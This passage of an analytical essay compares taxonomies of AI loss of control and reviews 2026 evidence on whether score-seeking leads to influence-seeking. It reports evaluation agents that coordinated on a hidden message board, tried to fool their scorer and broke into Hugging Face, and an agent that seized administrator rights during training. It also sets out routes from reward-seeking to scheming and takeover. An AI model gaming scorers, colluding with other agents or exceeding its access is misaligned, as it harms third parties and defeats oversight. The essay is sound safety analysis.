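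"Malfunctions" is an awkward heading for the passive form, because an AI system can do exactly what its owner asked, too quickly for anyone to follow, without malfunctioning. Bengio noted that passive scenarios had "received particularly limited study" and devoted most of the section to active ones.

A year later, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) moved the distinction to a footnote and limited the section to active loss of control. They refer readers to a new section, "Risks to human autonomy", for the passive form, and say it partly discusses similar scenarios. They place that section under systemic risks, which "result from widespread deployment" of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Passive loss of control has moved, at least in part, from malfunctions to systemic risks.

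Most of the new section concerns individuals. In one study, clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. In another experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. The section also discusses companion chatbots. The clinical study supports Clarke's point that people may lose the skills they would need to replace the systems. It provides much less evidence about a police force or legislature that follows misleading figures.

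Bengio and colleagues come closest to Part I when they list gaps in the evidence. They say that people with weaker decision-making skills might be unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that individual losses of autonomy might accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold and affect society more broadly. They call both possibilities "highly speculative". The discussion is probably not brief because of unfamiliarity with the subject, since the writing group included Kasirzadeh and Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

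Bengio and colleagues still discuss bad proxies in the section on loss of control, where they write that a model can become misaligned if its goal is "an imperfect proxy for the intended goal". Their example is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. As in DeepMind's 2022 table, Part I is therefore classified separately by cause and by path. Its cause falls under malfunctions and its path under systemic risks.

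The second edition also narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first edition had six sections on systemic risks: labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy and copyright. The second has only two, on labour markets and human autonomy. The dropped section on single points of failure is relevant to Part II, where the collapse comes from many automated systems failing together.

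"Systemic risk" has a different meaning in European Union law, where it refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models. The EU's code of practice for such models lists loss of control as a systemic risk, so a scenario that the *International AI Safety Report* classifies as a malfunction can count as one under the code.

### Grading loss of control by its outcome

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, began with the differences between such definitions. The EU code defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A broad reading covers a recent case in which a coding system deleted a production database after people had told it not to change anything. Bengio's 2025 definition would exclude the case because people could easily regain control. Stix and colleagues proposed three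 grades of seriousness to make such differences clearer.

They rate scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from acting further and by halting what it has already set in motion. They use economic loss as a stand-in for both, and because the loss from persistence is hard to estimate separately, they give each scenario the same estimate on both axes. Every scenario on their graph therefore lies on one diagonal line, so the two axes work as a single scale.

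A loss of *L* dollars scores 100 × log₁₀(*L*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). This gives 0 for a loss of $1 and 100 for a loss of $550 trillion.

| Grade | What it covers | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that is relatively easy to contain | Below about 62, or $1.4 billion |
| Bounded | Great damage that is difficult but possible to contain | Between Deviation and existential catastrophe |
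| Strict | Maximally severe and permanent events, such as human extinction | The top of the scale |

The lower boundary comes from an American government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation. For example, if Christiano's automated corporation that steals money and disappears took $500 million, it would score 59 (Deviation), while a theft of $5 billion would score 66 (Bounded).

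The grade would be the same whether the corporation stole because its developers had trained it to maximize profit or because it wanted influence. Stix and colleagues deliberately grouped scenarios by outcome because most had several cascading causes that they could not separate consistently. They consider causes later, when they discuss what might trigger a loss of control, which could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction" (a malfunction other than misalignment).

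They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 described the outcome in enough detail to estimate its cost. Eight of the 12 were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation, so they reserve the term "loss of control" for the two higher grades.

The need for a definite cost makes stories like Part I hard to grade, and a footnote explicitly excludes "human disempowerment, due to its uncertain nature". Stix and colleagues recognize that loss of control may be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say when people lost control and the damage has yet to appear, but they do not assign a grade to this kind of gradual story.

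Without the exclusion, both stories could pass through all three grades. Their early failures would be Deviations or Bounded, depending on the damage. The ending of Part I could be Strict even if nobody died, because Stix and colleagues set the threshold for existential catastrophe at the point where "humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense". But in their summary they describe Strict events as ending in human extinction, which would exclude a future where people survive with little influence. The same ambiguity applies to Part II if some people survive the collapse.

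Economic loss is also a poor measure of the harm in Part I, because wealth on paper keeps rising and no loss might appear in the figures for years. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic impact may not be a perfect proxy, and suggest that future work could measure effects on health or wellbeing. Self-reported wellbeing could also be misleading, since reported life satisfaction is one of the proxies Christiano warned about.

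### What the categories decide in practice

Choosing a category for Part I largely determines which remedies it receives.

| Category | Main remedies | Who would mainly act |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (Shah and colleagues) | Better oversight during training, then monitoring and limits on access | AI developers |
| Structural risk (Shah and colleagues) | Outside the paper's scope; often needs new norms or institutions | Governments and other institutions |
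| Active loss of control (Bengio and colleagues) | Alignment research, ways to examine how models work internally, monitoring, and possible rules on access | Researchers, developers and policymakers |
| Risks to human autonomy (Bengio and colleagues) | Teaching people to use AI well, tests for over-reliance, and designs that keep users mentally engaged | Employers, educators and designers |
| Bounded or Strict loss of control (Stix and colleagues) | Limits on where people deploy AI and what it can do there, plus emergency plans | Policymakers and organizations that use AI |

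Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering can make them very unlikely to cause severe harm. They also leave out structural risks, because each often needs its own approach and an AI developer has little power to create the necessary institutions. If Part I is classified as structural rather than as misalignment, it is therefore left off a developer's research agenda, and most of the work falls to others.

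One of their remedies, "amplified oversight", addresses the central problem in Part I quite directly by having AI help people judge work they could not judge well on their own. If this succeeded, developers could train systems on goals that are now hard to measure. Shah and colleagues add that regulators could then hold models to "fuzzy specifications". A city could ask for safer residents instead of fewer reported crimes. Someone would still have to make the city do this while its rivals competed on the reported figure.

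They also warn developers that training a system on its monitor's verdicts may teach it to hide bad behaviour from the monitor. The invented city's telephone survey failed for the same reason.

The DeepMind plan assumes that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort. If so, developers can test their methods as they go and find out which assumptions are wrong. Progress is also gradual in Part I, but testing would help there only if it measured something the systems had not already learned to satisfy.

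Each section of the *International AI Safety Report* lists possible mitigations and the difficulties policymakers face, without recommending specific policies. Moving passive loss of control to the section on autonomy therefore shifts attention from how developers train models to how people use them. Neither section's mitigations include changing what companies or police forces are rewarded for, which would be the most direct institutional remedy for Part I.

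Stix and colleagues avoid the question of motive by restricting what an AI system can do. They chose this approach because researchers disagree about which capabilities or tendencies would lead to loss of control. Policymakers can decide now whether a system belongs in a high-stakes setting, what tools it needs there, and what it may do with them. If the city barred its system from contacting victims or editing crime records, the system could not suppress reports in those ways, whether it had learned policy B or policy C.

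The difficulty is that they would allow a system whatever it needs for its intended task, and a police force may sincerely believe its system needs to contact victims. Stix and colleagues also expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more access over time. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. Even solving alignment would not make this state safe, because pure malfunctions could still occur. Testing, monitoring and emergency plans would have to prevent a trigger from leading to disaster.

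This fits Part II better than Part I, which has no trigger for an emergency plan to respond to.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* offers a way to avoid choosing a single category. It lists sudden and gradual loss of control separately and attaches remedies to seven features of a risk, including intent, the number of agents involved, and whether the harm follows a simple chain of causes. For risks that develop through feedback and cascades, which people often call structural, it recommends analyzing the whole system and regulating its dependencies. For risks with many agents, it recommends mapping how those agents interact. Both sets of remedies could apply to Part I, along with better training objectives.

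The same paper includes sudden loss of control partly because leading AI companies already base capability tests on it, but it gives no such reason for including gradual loss of control. A company can test before release whether a model can deceive people or copy itself to another server, but that test won't show how many institutions will later depend on the model or what they will ask it to maximize.

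## Evidence from 2026 on whether pursuing a score leads to seeking influence

Many classifications separate the two stories by the AI systems' goal, which is a good score in Part I and influence in Part II. When Christiano told Ngo in 2021 that the first story fades into the second, there was little evidence from real systems either way. By 2026 leading models routinely cheated to score well, and in July some of them broke into another company's computers in the process.

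### Reward-seeking and scheming

Christiano addressed the question in *Returning to ARC* (2026), published after the July break-in to announce his return to the Alignment Research Center. He wrote that modern AI systems "are not aligned with human intent", and that developers will probably train increasingly powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed, or appear to succeed, at a task.

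He described two ways this could go wrong. In the first, developers penalize the bad behaviour they notice, and training produces a model that still seeks reward but tries harder to avoid penalties. He thought evidence from the past few years had made this look more likely. In the second, a model acquires an ambitious real-world goal and schemes to achieve it. It would do whatever made it look aligned in evaluations, so further training might make it smarter without correcting the goal.

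The reward-seeker resembles the systems in Part I, and the schemer resembles those in Part II. This comparison is an interpretation, because Christiano does not mention his two stories in the post. It also leaves out what Part I says about institutions and competition. But he now treats both kinds of system as possible causes of a takeover attempt, whereas in his 2019 reply to Maxwell he played down the risk from reward-seekers.

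Christiano guessed there is a 20–30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he meant that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He called it a coincidence that this figure is close to his overall probability of an AI takeover. People might still avoid a takeover if existing methods fail, by finding new ones or agreeing not to build uncontrollable AI. A takeover could also happen even if the methods could work, because developers might apply them badly.

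One commenter thought the estimate was far too optimistic. The commenter argued that most of what developers call alignment is ordinary reward training on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no current technique has a real chance of working on much more capable systems. Christiano replied that he counted such training among existing methods and gave it a higher chance of helping.

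### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a target program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

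Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that one agent set up the main unsanctioned message board, which others soon discovered. Roughly 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

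Within hours of the board's first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. However, they believed the scorer would read a transcript of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

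METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined around the busiest hour. Most had several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Attackers, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
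| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same analysis attributed about 60 of the 100 mainly to a desire to understand the scorer, and about 30 to a desire to find solutions or records. OpenAI's simpler account is that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. The difference matters because stealing an answer is a shortcut through the task, whereas an agent that studies the scorer when it already has the answer is pursuing the evaluation itself, much as the police in Part I work on the crime figures instead of reducing crime.

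Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

The agents did some things that a pure reward-seeker would have little reason to do. They shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the others useful information. Some of the agents that ran these experiments had less to lose, because they believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks they generalized from this to working together through improvised channels.

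### How far the evidence on motive goes

METR warned that it had not had time to check the table's classifications in detail. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR did not catch any of them lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

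Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, and about 7 per cent contained actions that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR stated that no removal affected its conclusions, except where noted in the report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. Their investigation did not cover how the model's behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

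Even a perfect record would not show whether an agent wants a high score for its own sake or as a step towards something else. In the invented city, policy B wants low crime figures and policy C wants to keep its position, but both would study how the city checks its figures. The transcripts show agents reasoning about the scorer, so we know what they were trying to do that week but not what they would do with more power.

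Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to measure reward-seeking without relying on a model's stated reasons. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents implied that the grader rewards one style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then counted how often each copy used the first style. If the first copy used it 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the "grader gap" would be 50 points, which is the effect of changing only these beliefs. A gap near zero would mean that the model did not consistently side with either authority.

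They applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in a late version than in an early one.

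This is better evidence than the incident that training can make a model care about its grader, because the researchers changed the model's beliefs and observed the effect. But o3 was an older model by then, and Højmark and colleagues say they do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect another goal.

OpenAI's review of its training records connects the two kinds of evidence. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a local website that had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights over the computer it was using, changed the time and received a reward. This is a very small example of an agent gaining control of something because control improved its score. Unauthorized probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that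 led the attack.

### From cheating to takeover

Christiano thinks very little separates the July attack from an attempt to seize a government. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that to get from one to the other "you just scale up similar behavior to smarter and smarter models". As in his 2023 talk, he argues that penalizing a model for cheating may only teach it to cheat where nobody can penalize it. Such a model has reason to keep people from noticing, and to stop them from regaining control and retraining it. A weak system cannot do this, but a very powerful one that companies use everywhere might be able to do it permanently. That would be a takeover, and it could happen without any change in the model's motive.

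The incident supports only the beginning of this argument. The agents knowingly broke rules to improve their chances of a good score, and gathered access that might be useful later. But METR found that they mostly tried to deceive automated systems. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, although a few wrote harmless-looking descriptions for malicious submissions to Hugging Face. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers. If Christiano's argument is right, penalties will give later models a stronger reason to hide from people, but the incident cannot test that. He does not expect existing systems to take over, because they focus on their immediate task and would take over only if it helped with that task.

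Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives a fuller account of the steps. It uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. Such a motive might be to get reward for the current task, to have training reinforce each of the system's actions, or to be deployed by developers.

According to the essay, most such systems are safer than schemers. Their wants are often easy to satisfy, so they have less reason to overthrow anyone. A system that wants reward only for its current task does not share a goal with its other copies, and would report another copy's misconduct if doing so earned it reward. Such systems also tend to misbehave early and visibly. However, a system that wants to be the one developers deploy has reason to hide its misconduct, which makes it close to a schemer. Policy C in the invented city is a system of this type.

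Redwood Research proposes four routes by which fitness-seeking could still lead to human disempowerment.

The first is work that is good only where someone can check it. AI companies increasingly use AI to develop further AI. Experiments and benchmarks show fairly quickly whether a new model is more capable, but it is much harder to tell whether research into its safety is sound. Capabilities could therefore improve quickly while the safety work only looked impressive. The essay says that with pure fitness-seekers "you get exactly what you measure", and refers readers to Christiano. This is close to Part I, but it happens inside AI companies rather than across society.

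On the second route, the motives change after deployment. One copy might acquire an ambitious long-term goal by chance, or because someone gave it a very ambitious task. A copy that had learned to seek reward might also end up where nobody gives any, and it is hard to predict what it would then conclude about its purpose. The copy could pass its new goal to others through shared notes or memory. The goal may spread because a copy that has it has reason to recruit others, and copies that want reward today have little reason to resist. The system would then have changed from the kind described in Part I to the kind described in Part II.

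The third route depends on a person or another AI system trying to take power. If a system is easy to satisfy, they could easily bribe it by promising it whatever it wants in return for help.

In the fourth route, fitness-seekers take control for themselves. Even a system that wants little is most likely to get it if nobody can interfere, and a sufficiently capable system might find disempowering people more reliable than trusting them. Developers could make this more likely by repeatedly training away the misconduct they see, because this would leave systems that plan further ahead and are better at hiding.

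The last three routes all lead from pursuing a score to a loss of control, but the original motive lasts to the end only in the fourth. The essay's author doubts that a desire for reward on one short task would directly motivate a system to take over the world. By the time AI systems are capable of a takeover, other pressures may have given them more ambitious goals. So the essay supports a weaker claim than Christiano's, namely that score-seeking makes influence-seeking more likely, even if one does not simply turn into the other.

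The incident complicates this analysis because the agents cooperated far more than selfish reward-seekers should, which removes one of the expected obstacles to a joint takeover. Of 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. Projects evidently spread quickly between copies, as the second route requires. However, the project that spread was a plan to cheat on a test, and METR did not report agents adopting a long-term goal.

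### Reasons to expect less influence-seeking

OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" and attributes the behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI had also removed some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In later preliminary experiments, it gave models the instructions and software it uses in its products, and their tendency to break into off-limits systems during the same test fell by a factor of more than 100.

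If that result holds up, the tendency depends heavily on circumstances. This counts against the idea that a capable score-seeker will take whatever access it can wherever it works. It is weaker evidence about Christiano's main concern, because a model that avoids penalties would also behave better when its instructions suggest that someone is watching. OpenAI was also assessing its own products. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

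Influence-seekers in Part II protect their positions, whereas some of these agents gave up their own runs to help the group, a difference that instructions do not explain. Ethical concerns also occasionally limited what agents did. One asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset from the computer they had broken into. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the first complied. METR found such restraint rare, but it suggests that these systems had a mixture of motives, as Christiano had told Ngo to expect.

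This evidence concerns what individual AI systems, or groups of them, do to get a good score. It makes Part I's claim that optimizers will work against people who try to correct them more believable, a claim the DeepMind team had left out of its version. It is much less informative about whether companies, police forces and legislatures will come to depend on systems that pursue bad proxies, or whether competition will keep these institutions from stopping.

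OpenAI's own conduct is a small example of an institution carrying on after a warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board during an earlier run of the same test. According to OpenAI, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. But OpenAI could still shut down the main model, and it did. By the late stages of Part I, people depend too heavily on the systems to do the same.
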